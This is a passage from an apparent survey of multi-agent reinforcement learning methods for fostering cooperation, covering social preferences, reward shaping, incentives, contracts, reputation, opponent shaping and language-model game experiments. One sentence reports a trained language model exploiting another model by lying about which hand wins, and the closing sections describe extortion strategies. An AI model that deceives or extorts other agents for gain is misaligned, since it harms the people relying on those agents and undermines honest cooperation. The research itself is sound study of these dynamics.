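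Aversion to being ahead also leaves agents open to exploitation. It worked in Cleanup only when a large part of the group had it, because a few such agents would end up cleaning for everyone else.

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020) used this kind of preference to speed up turn-taking in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*. Two Q-learners each chose between a large and a small reward, and neither received anything if they chose the same one. The researchers reduced an agent's reward whenever its last two rewards added up to less than its co-player's. The agents then learned to take turns at the large reward much sooner. Ordinary Q-learners could need more than 100,000 rounds in the simpler version of the game, whereas people needed about 25. Although the paper calls this loss aversion, the formula penalises an agent for being behind the other, not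 for losing something it already had.

### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a target for how rewards should be distributed. They borrow the idea of social value orientation from psychology and express the distribution as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

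The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn anything. The agent learns from

Uᵢ = rᵢ − k |θ* − θ|

where θ* is its target angle and *k* is the weight on reaching it.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. Five randomly chosen agents played each episode. In some populations all agents had the same target angle, and in others the angles were mixed. The table shows average collective return and equality.

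| Target angle | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 0°** | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| **All 45°** | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| **All 90°** | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| **Mixed, average 45°** | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| **Mixed, average 75°** | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with a target of 45° barely improved on selfish ones in Cleanup. This can happen because the angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so a group can meet its target while everyone earns very little.

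Populations of pure altruists earned much more reward but shared it very unevenly. Even if every agent learns only to increase the others' rewards, someone still has to collect the apples. Most agents specialised in helping, while a few received nearly all the rewards.

In the mixed populations with an average of 75°, agents with higher targets cleaned more in Cleanup and more often spared the last apple in a patch in Harvest. They also tended to go to the river while there were still apples to pick.

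McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but their experiment does not separate the effect of diversity from that of the average angle. They did not train a uniform population at 75°, the average at which mixed populations did best. At 45°, the only average at which they tested both uniform and mixed populations, the mixed ones earned slightly more in both games, but their earnings were less equal in Cleanup.

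### Combining altruism and fairness

Prosocial rewards encourage agents to help but ignore who benefits, while inequity aversion can be satisfied by equal poverty. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines the two in one formula. For two agents with positive returns, it is

u = (s R₁^ρ + (1 − s) R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *s* is the weight on the agent's own return R₁. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality. With equal weights, returns of 9 and 1 are worth 5 at ρ = 1 but only 4 at ρ = 0.5. Returns of 5 and 5 are worth 5 in both cases.

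The formula uses returns from the current step onwards instead of rewards already received, so an agent that has just cleaned the river can get credit for the apples that grow afterwards. The table shows results for two agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts fail. An agent counts as a cleaner if it tried to clean at least 50 times per episode.

| Reward | Collective return per episode | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
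|---|---|---|
| **Own reward only** | 120 | 0 of 10 |
| **Average of both rewards** | 180 | 0 of 10 |
| **Inequity aversion** | 140 | 2 of 10 |
| **Altruism and fairness** | 310 | 9 of 10 |

When each agent received the average of both rewards, one agent did all the cleaning. The pair tried to clean almost as often as the agents with the combined preference, but earned much less per attempt. Varying the two parameters separately showed that altruism increased total cleaning, while fairness mainly spread it more evenly. But equality collapsed if the weight on an agent's own return was too low, much as it did among McKee and colleagues' altruists.

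The combined preference also did best in Harvest, but that comparison used a single random seed, and most of the results involve only two agents. Agents with the combined preference tended not to punish free riders. They also learned more slowly than the others, because another agent's returns are often unrelated to what the learner did.

### When agents cannot see one another's rewards

All these preferences need the other agents' rewards as input. Those rewards are easy to get in a simulator but rarely available elsewhere. Competing car manufacturers, for example, have no reason to reveal what their cars' software is designed to maximise.

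Mohamed and colleagues let each agent estimate the others' rewards from its own experience. The agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies this model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what reward it would have received in that agent's place. Designers can add the estimates to the agent's reward or use them to adjust how strongly it learns from each action. The agents still need one another's observations and actions during training.

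One test was Escape Room, where five agents can each pull a lever, wait at a door or do nothing. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever. If at least three agents pull it at once, every agent at the door earns 10, so the group can earn at most 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Ordinary PPO agents never learned to pull the lever and earned nothing. The best agents with estimated rewards reached 17, as did the best that saw the true rewards.

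In Clean Up, inequity aversion worked better when agents estimated each other's rewards than when they used the true ones. An agent that has just eaten an apple is ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples too. With the true rewards, a strong penalty for being ahead made agents stop eating altogether. Agents that estimated rewards also predicted what the others would earn later, so they avoided this mistake.

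That prediction caused problems when agents could see only part of the map. It relied on what was visible around another agent at that moment, so inequity-averse agents perceived inequalities that did not exist and stopped cooperating, even though their estimates of immediate rewards were still accurate. Agents that used the estimates only to adjust their learning were less affected.

In Commons Harvest, the best agents with estimated rewards doubled the collective return of ordinary PPO agents, but agents with access to true rewards did even better. One agent got almost all of the extra apples.

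A further problem is that agents may value the same thing differently. In another version of Clean Up, two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Their co-players could not discover this by imagining themselves in the same position. Still, the best agents with estimated rewards divided the returns more evenly than agents that saw the true ones. None of the methods gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. Seeing the numbers is thus not enough to decide what a fair division would be. (Another approach infers rewards from people's rankings of behaviour.)

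### Shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

The changes described so far alter the agents' incentives, so they can create or remove equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts them with potential-based shaping, which gives agents hints without changing which joint policies are equilibria. Giving both agents in the prisoner's dilemma the sum of their rewards, by contrast, changes the game so that mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

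The designer assigns each state a potential Φ, a number that expresses how promising the state looks. When the environment moves from state *x* to state *x′*, the agent receives an extra reward

F(x, x′) = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

Suppose that in Cleanup, with γ = 0.9, the potential is 10 when an agent is at the river and 0 when it is in the apple field. Walking to the river gives the agent a reward of 9. Walking straight back gives it −10, which is −9 after one step of discounting, so the rewards for the round trip sum to zero. With a plain bonus of 9 for every arrival, the agent could earn rewards by walking back and forth without cleaning.

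The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. All the intermediate potentials drop out, and the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

where x₀ is the first state and x_T the last. If the potential of every final state is zero, only −Φ(x₀) is left, which is the same for every policy. The shaping therefore changes every return by the same amount and cannot make a worse policy look better in the end.

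*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the single-agent proofs to several learners, each of which can have its own potential. When the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping shifts all of an agent's returns from a given state by the same amount, so a change of policy that did not benefit the agent before still does not. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) also proved the converse, that extra reward of any other form can change the equilibria of some games. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the guarantee holds even if only some agents use shaping.

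For a single agent, shaping thus affects only how quickly it finds an optimal policy. With several agents, it can also affect the outcome, because a game may have more than one equilibrium. For Q-learners, shaping is equivalent to changing their initial estimates, which can determine where learning ends, as they did for the Q-learners that moved from defection to win-stay lose-shift. In a stag hunt on a map, a higher potential near the stag could bring both hunters there early in training, giving them more chances to discover that hunting together works. Hunting hares separately would still be an equilibrium, but the learners would be less likely to settle on it.

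In *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, Devlin, Kudenko and Grześ tested such hints in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball from the other. The hints encouraged players to keep their distance from teammates or to take on particular roles. Devlin and Kudenko later wrote in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that shaping can help groups of agents learn faster and reach a better final joint policy. A badly chosen potential can presumably also steer them towards a worse equilibrium, since shaping is guaranteed to preserve the set of equilibria but not which one the agents reach.

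Potential-based shaping cannot make cooperation an equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the repeated game, where cooperation can also be an equilibrium, shaping could help agents learn to cooperate. In Cleanup, a potential that is higher near the river may lead agents to try cleaning sooner, but an agent that does better by leaving the cleaning to others will still eventually learn to do so.

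Proofs that learning converges also don't guarantee the best outcome for the group. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, independent policy-gradient learners converge to a Nash equilibrium if each agent's reward is the sum of a common part and a part that depends only on its own action. The donation game has this form, and its only equilibrium is mutual defection. A fully shared reward also has this form, but learners in the climbing game can still settle on a reward of 7 when 11 is possible.

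## Gifts, sanctions, contracts and reputation among agents

A designer who builds altruism or fairness into an agent's reward decides in advance how much the others' rewards count for that agent. Agents can also change one another's rewards by paying for help, fining free riders or agreeing on payments beforehand. They can remain selfish and still cooperate, as long as they recover what they spend on influencing others.

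### Gifts

The simplest mechanism gives each agent an extra action that passes reward to others. In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) tested it with ten independent Q-learners in the apple orchard of Perolat and colleagues. The game split each gift of 1 reward equally among the agents within range, which learned from it as they would from an apple. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for where gifts came from. Under one, the giver lost 1 reward. Under the other two, gifts came from a separate budget, which was either fixed at 40 per episode or grew by 1 for every two apples the agent collected.

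Gifts helped only when the giver lost something by giving. The groups without this loss, including one with no gifts, emptied the orchard between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500. The groups whose givers did lose something had only a brief dip and reached their final level nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

Generosity explains little of this. Agents sometimes gave at random while exploring, and lost reward only if others were in range. Lupu and Precup suggest that they therefore learned early to remove nearby agents with the beam, and could already aim it when apples became scarce. Giving may also have made agents become greedy more slowly. When the researchers switched off both gifts and the beam midway through training, agents that had been able to give harvested more sustainably than the others. But by the end of training, all groups harvested greedily without the beam, and the agents that could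 give had practically stopped doing so.

Selfish agents have good reason to stop giving gifts. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) prove that in any game played once, an agent gets more reward by keeping its gift, whatever the others do. Gifts therefore leave the equilibria unchanged. In repeated play, giving can benefit the giver if others respond to it, but agents then have to recognise who gives and who only takes. Lupu and Precup's agents could not do this because they could not tell one another apart. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent instead divides its reward according to its relationship with each of the others.

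Gifts can still affect which equilibrium agents reach. In Wang and colleagues' stag hunt, agents earned 2 each for hunting together and 1 for foraging, while an agent that hunted alone lost 6. Allowing gifts of 10 raised the share of runs that ended with both agents hunting from 8.6% to 21.4%. When the loss for hunting alone was 10, the share rose from 0% to 19.0% with gifts, but when the loss was only 2, it fell slightly, from 25.4% to 22.0%.

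Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts early in training, which they say offset the risk of hunting alone. But both agents act at the same time, so a gift raises the recipient's average payoff equally whether it hunts or forages. The benefit must therefore come from how the extra actions change the course of learning, so it is hard to predict for other games.

### Learned incentives

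When one agent rewards another for helping, the benefit may take many episodes to appear, because the recipient changes its behaviour only as it learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode, so it tends to miss this benefit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) solve this problem in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* with a method called LIO. Each agent has a policy for its own actions and a separate neural network, the incentive function, that sets how much to reward other agents for their actions.

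Learning proceeds in four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and reward one another.
2. Each recipient updates its policy using its total reward, including the incentives.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function according to how much the recipients' new behaviour raised its own return from the environment.

Let θ stand for the parameters of a recipient's policy π, and η for those of the giver's incentive function. With a learning rate β, the recipient's update is

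θ′ = θ + β Σₜ Gₜ(η) ∇ log π(aₜ)

Here Gₜ(η) is the recipient's return from step *t* onwards, and ∇ log π(aₜ) is the change in parameters that makes the action it took more likely. Paying for an action raises the return that follows it, so the recipient will choose that action more often. The giver then updates its incentive function:

η ← η + λ [ (∂θ′/∂η)ᵀ ∇J(θ′) − α ∇L(η) ]

The first factor in the brackets measures how the incentive changed the recipient's policy, and the second measures how that policy affects the giver's return J from the environment. L is the total amount the giver gave in the first episode, α is the weight on L, and λ is the giver's learning rate. If there are several recipients, the giver adds up the effects on all of them.

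Yang and colleagues tested the method in Escape Room, the lever-and-door game that Mohamed and colleagues later used. In the two-agent version, only one agent has to pull the lever for the other to earn a reward of 10. If the second agent gives its partner 2 for pulling the lever, it still gains 8 overall, and its partner gains 1.

A simplified calculation shows why α, the weight on cost, matters. Suppose the recipient pulls the lever half the time, the giver always waits at the door, the payment is 1 and β is 0.1. A small increase in the payment then raises the giver's next return by 0.0625 per unit and the amount paid by 0.5 per unit, so the giver will raise its offer only if α is below 0.125. The update counts the full cost but only the benefit of one learning step, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the cost can drive incentives to zero before they have a measurable effect.

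In 20 runs with two agents and 20 with three, LIO came close to the best possible group returns of 9 and 8. Ordinary policy-gradient learners with a "give reward" action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely. In Cleanup, two LIO agents divided the work. One cleaned the river, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Late in training, the collector also began rewarding cleaning attempts that missed, probably because its partner no longer missed and it had unlearned the difference between hits and misses.

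LIO does not guarantee a fair outcome. In one prisoner's dilemma, each agent receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 0 and the cooperator receives −3. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate in this game, but an LIO agent playing against an ordinary learner defected and rewarded its partner for cooperating. A reward just above 1 is enough to induce cooperation, and it leaves the partner barely better off than under mutual defection.

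Recipients cannot refuse a payment either. The method also assumes that the giver knows how the recipients learn. A version that estimated their policies also solved the Escape Room, though more slowly, and still needed to know their observations and rewards. (Agents can also influence one another's learning through their ordinary actions.)

### Acknowledgements and reward differences

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, use a fixed protocol, MATE, that needs much less information. After each step, an agent checks whether its situation has improved or at least held steady:

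r + γV(next) − V(now) ≥ 0

where V is its own estimate of future returns. If so, it thanks its neighbours by sending each a token worth *x*, which they add to their reward. A neighbour that is satisfied once it has counted the token sends back a reward of *x*. One that is still dissatisfied sends back a penalty of *x*. An agent that thanks a co-player it has just exploited therefore gets a fine in return.

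In MATE, sending a token lowers the sender's reward only if the recipient rejects it. The designer builds the exchange into the agents, so they do not learn whether to take part. In three social dilemmas, Phan and colleagues found much more cooperation with MATE than with earlier methods in which agents reward one another.

The token has to be large enough for the game. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* derives the condition for the prisoner's dilemma:

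x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

With the payoffs in Yang and colleagues' game, a token must be worth at least 1 to prevent defection. If the environment's rewards were ten times larger but the dilemma were otherwise the same, the minimum would rise to 10, and a token worth 2 would no longer be enough.

The paper's own method, DRIVE, replaces fixed tokens with differences in reward. An agent whose situation has not worsened sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the number it received. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, while each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own reward. If one agent keeps exploiting another in the prisoner's dilemma, these adjustments swap their payoffs.

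The table shows what an agent earns under each arrangement.

| | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No exchange** | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| **Tokens worth 2** | 3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| **Reward differences** | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

With either exchange, cooperating is better whatever the co-player does. Reward differences also scale with the rewards, so they still work if all payoffs are multiplied by ten.

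Both methods did well in Coins and in a 12-agent version of Harvest while rewards stayed fixed. The researchers then made rewards rise, fade or fluctuate during training. Under DRIVE, cooperation dipped only briefly, when rewards came close to zero. Under MATE, cooperation fell in all but one case, sometimes below the level of agents without incentives. LIO held up only in the four-agent version of Coins.

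Other methods also try to avoid fixed tokens. *MEDIATE* (2024) derives token values from the agents' own estimates of future returns. In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange*, Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026) report that four agents learned faster than with MATE when they shared signals of improvement and penalised themselves for inequality.

DRIVE depends on honest reports, and false reports can lead to undeserved penalties. It also compares agents' rewards rather than their behaviour, so an agent that consistently receives more reward because it is more skilful would presumably be penalised too. An owner who wanted their agent to receive as much reward as possible would have reason to remove the protocol.

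### Binding contracts

A contract lets agents agree on transfers of reward before they act. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, add a stage to the game in which one agent proposes a contract and every other agent can veto it. The contract specifies how much reward passes between agents for each combination of state and actions, and can include a transfer for signing. The transfers are automatic and always add up to zero. Agents can still act as they like, but they learn from their rewards after the transfers.

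The contract example uses the same prisoner's dilemma. Under the contract, an agent that defects pays the other 1.5, so the payments cancel if both defect.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now the best reply to either action, as it would be with any fine above 1. Selfish agents have reason to sign the contract because they can each expect −1 with it and −2 without it. In Cleanup, an agent that wants to collect apples could offer another agent a payment for every polluted square it cleans.

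Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents see the full state and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total return. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy from any state onwards, which rules out empty threats. In experiments with up to eight agents in games such as Cleanup and Harvest, their training method did about as well as or better than a central controller after a fixed amount of training.

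In theory, the proposer takes the entire gain, because the other agents will accept any offer that leaves them no worse off than before. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could demand almost 1 for signing. It would then end up with nearly 0, and its co-player with nearly −2, the payoff from mutual defection. Contracts also require a way to detect violations and collect payments. A simulator provides both, but agents with different owners would need an institution they all trust.

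### Sanctions and the cost of punishing

Agents can also fine one another without a prior agreement, but the agent that imposes a fine then loses reward too. In one version of Clean Up, an agent could give up 4 points to take 40 from another. Suppose a fine makes a free rider clean enough to produce ten more apples, which a group of five shares equally. The group gains 10 points, but the agent that imposed the fine gets only 2 of them after giving up 4, so each agent would prefer that another impose the fine.

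Agents that cooperate but leave the punishing to others are called second-order free riders. One solution is to punish them too, but then agents can leave that punishing to others as well. Another is to give agents a direct motive to punish, as with the inequity-averse agents in Harvest. Their fines used up much of what their group earned.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn when to punish. Each agent sees all sanctions in the group, but not the others' rewards or policies. It trains a classifier on these sanctions to predict whether the group would approve or disapprove of a behaviour. It also has an added motivation to punish whatever the group disapproves of. If some agents happen to punish a behaviour early on, others learn to do the same, and a shared norm can develop.

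Vinitsky and colleagues found that norms emerged, and examined when they helped the group. The built-in motive gives agents a reason to punish even when they lose more than they gain by it. It does not ensure that the norm is useful, because agents would learn to punish harmless behaviour in the same way.

### Reputation among people and agents

Sanctions can be as mild as a bad reputation, which players can impose without any sacrifice. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared 120 people with 120 trained agents playing Clean Up in groups of five, under two conditions. In one, players could identify each other and knew how much each had cleaned, while in the other they were anonymous and could not reliably track contributions.

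The agents were independent learners with an additional reward for reputation:

−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

Here *c* is the agent's own contribution to cleaning and c̄ is the observed or estimated group average. The weight α was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β between 0.16 and 0.20. The penalty for contributing less than average was therefore about 15 times the penalty for contributing more than average by the same amount.

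Both people and agents cleaned more and collected more apples when they were identifiable. Both shared the work more often by taking turns going to the river to clean than by looking after separate stretches of it. Groups that took turns more consistently tended to earn more, though turn-taking may not have caused the higher earnings.

The agents' response to anonymity is not surprising, because their extra reward depends on information that anonymity hides. The turn-taking is stronger evidence for the model, since the reward formula does not specify when or where to clean. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues stress in a later version of the study, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), that other models might fit the same results. They do not claim that a concern for reputation made people cooperate.

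### Four mechanisms tested on language models

Each of these experiments used agents built for one mechanism, which makes the mechanisms hard to compare. Language models can read the rules of any game, so *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same six models several mechanisms to use. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They were told to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game.

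In the repeated games, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. In the reputation games, players changed partners every round and saw records of their new partner's last three rounds. One version also showed how that partner's earlier co-players had behaved.

The third mechanism was a mediator, which plays for anyone who chooses to delegate. A mediator that cooperates if everyone delegates and defects otherwise protects anyone who delegates in a prisoner's dilemma from being exploited. The fourth was a contract. For both mediators and contracts, each model proposed one, the group voted, and each player then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

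The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The second column shows these payoffs after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | not tested |
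| **Reputation, with co-players' records** | 0.23 | not tested |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, and selection reduced cooperation further by removing the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured cooperation because models that used the mechanism well earned more. This differs from learning because the models themselves did not change.

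Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the more detailed form of reputation. Where the game continues over several rounds, this requires a high enough chance of another round. An 80% chance was enough in these games, so reputation did not do so poorly for lack of incentives. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with new partners that had no record, so a good reputation brought little reward. People in Clean Up responded much better to being identifiable, but their groups stayed together during a round, whereas the models kept changing partners.

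Contracts did better than mediation in the mixed population mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. The results also depended on the quality of the proposed contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of them made cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case, and sometimes better. In a trust game, where one player invests and the other can share the returns, most models proposed contracts that did this only 50% to 67% of the time.

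Contracts raised total payoffs, but some models earned much more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. GPT-4o and Qwen also failed to solve a stag hunt with contracts, although that game requires no payments. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

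## Agents that take each other's learning into account

Payments and fines change what a co-player learns, but so do an agent's ordinary actions. If an agent cooperates only with those that cooperate, a co-player that learns from its own rewards will find that cooperating earns it more. Independent learners overlook this influence because they treat their co-players as part of the environment. A learning-aware agent considers how its behaviour will change what its co-players learn. Researchers call this influence opponent shaping, even when both agents can gain from it.

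### Anticipating the co-player's next step

The best-known method of this kind is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected returns. An independent learner adjusts θ¹ to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²), as if θ² were fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

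where Δθ² is the learning step it expects its co-player to take next. It assumes that the co-player is an ordinary policy-gradient learner with step size η:

Δθ² = η ∇₂V²

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ². For small steps, and with δ as the agent's own step size, its update is

Δθ¹ = δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The first term is the ordinary learning update. The extra term combines how much the agent would gain from a change in its co-player's policy (∇₂V¹) with how the agent's own policy affects the direction of the co-player's learning (∇₁∇₂V²). It therefore favours policies that teach the co-player to act in ways that benefit the agent.

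A simplified version of the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9 shows the effect. Suppose the co-player cooperates half the time, and the agent's probability of cooperating is *k* higher if the co-player cooperated in the last round. Cooperating lowers the co-player's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 3*k*, which is worth 2.7*k* after discounting. The co-player will therefore learn to cooperate more once *k* exceeds about 0.37.

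An independent learner never raises *k* that far. As long as the co-player's behaviour stays the same, responding to it lowers the agent's payoff by 0.45 per round for each unit of *k*. The LOLA agent also takes into account the co-player's next learning step. Each unit of *k* raises the co-player's incentive to cooperate by 2.7, and the co-player's cooperation is worth 3 to the agent, so starting from *k* = 0 the extra term is 2.7 × 3 × η = 8.1η. This exceeds 0.45 if η is above about 0.056, and the agent then becomes more responsive. In a single-round game, the co-player gains 1 by defecting whatever the agent does, so the extra term is zero and LOLA agents learn to defect like any others.

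Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Yang and colleagues later used, −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 per round, while LOLA pairs averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, although ordinary Q-learners cannot settle on that policy. When the LOLA agents estimated the gradients from play instead of calculating them exactly, their average fell to −1.17. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while independent learners took coins of either colour.

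In these tests, each LOLA agent had access to its co-player's parameters. When the agents in Coins had to infer the parameters from behaviour, the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour fell to about 60%.

### When both agents use LOLA

If both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) similarly explains that LOLA agents can fail because each pushes ahead, expecting the other to respond. This can move them away from stable outcomes.

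One possible remedy is for an agent to assume that its co-player also uses LOLA. When Foerster and colleagues paired such an agent with an ordinary LOLA agent, the two earned −1.17 and −1.14, less than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA agents earned in the same test. Further levels of anticipation do not reliably help either. In a simple game called Tandem, Willi and colleagues measured the mismatch between the updates that agents expected and those that followed. Going from one level to six reduced the mismatch from 0.08 to 0.000002 when learning steps were small, but raised it from 128 to 131,072 when steps were ten times larger.

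Willi and colleagues' method, COLA, trains neural networks to find a pair of update rules in which each correctly accounts for the other. It worked with a wider range of step sizes than LOLA, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it achieved close to the best total payoff, though without finding tit-for-tat. But Willi and colleagues also proved that agents with consistent assumptions can still leave stable outcomes, so inconsistency was not the cause of that problem. *Stable Opponent Shaping* blends LOLA with a more stable rule and guarantees convergence to stable outcomes, but keeps the inconsistent assumption.

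### Learning over many updates

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), introduced in 2022 by a team including Foerster and Willi, treats a series of training episodes as one long game in which each episode is a single move. The agent learns which moves lead to good returns after its co-player has updated many times. The agent does not need to know how the co-player learns.

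The drawback of M-FOS is the amount of training it takes. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) point out in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that an M-FOS agent has to train against co-players that researchers repeatedly reset to their starting policies. Resetting them is easy in a simulator but unrealistic if the co-players belong to someone with different interests.

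### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a much simpler form of opponent shaping. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an action is than what the policy achieves on average in the same situation. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes an action more likely if its own advantage A¹ is positive. An agent that uses advantage alignment learns from

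A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

where the sum runs over earlier steps *k*, A² is the co-player's advantage, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum records how well the agent has recently been doing. If it is positive, the agent learns to take actions that benefit its co-player, and if it is negative, actions that harm it.

Suppose an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its co-player, and βγ is 0.5. If the sum is 1, the action's value for learning is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the agent becomes more likely to take it. If the sum is −1, the value is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, so the agent becomes less likely to take it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

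Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update can be written in a similar form under certain conditions. Their version needs no second derivatives, so it works with much larger networks, but it needs the other agents' advantages during training, and therefore information about their rewards.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in three two-player games, even when they had started out fairly cooperative.

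In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand, and coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange messages, then both propose how many coins they should get. They do best over many rounds if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each player 50 per round on average. Two greedy players split the coins equally and earn 27.5 each on average.

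The table shows average rewards in this game for a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, after three kinds of training.

| Training | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy player | Greedy player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own reward only** | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Sum of both rewards** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Models trained on the sum of rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy players exploited them. Models trained with advantage alignment gained less from cooperation but were much harder to exploit.

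Piche and colleagues also trained an ordinary learner against fixed opponents. It learned to take most of the gains against GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, sometimes by lying about which hand wins, but it learned to cooperate with a model trained with advantage alignment. But training was not fully reliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down.

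### Extortion

An agent that can teach its co-player may also use this ability to exploit the other agent. When Zhou and colleagues paired an M-FOS agent with an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the M-FOS agent earned −0.65 per round, more than the −1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The ordinary learner earned −1.88, barely more than it would have earned from mutual defection. A LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner also earned more than its partner, −1.30 compared with −1.52.

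In 2012, Press and Dyson discovered that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a linear relationship between both players' long-run payoffs while remembering only the last round, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains. Extortion strategies set this relationship so that the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of its co-player's gain.

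For example, in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player can ensure that it earns three times as much as its co-player by cooperating with the following probabilities.

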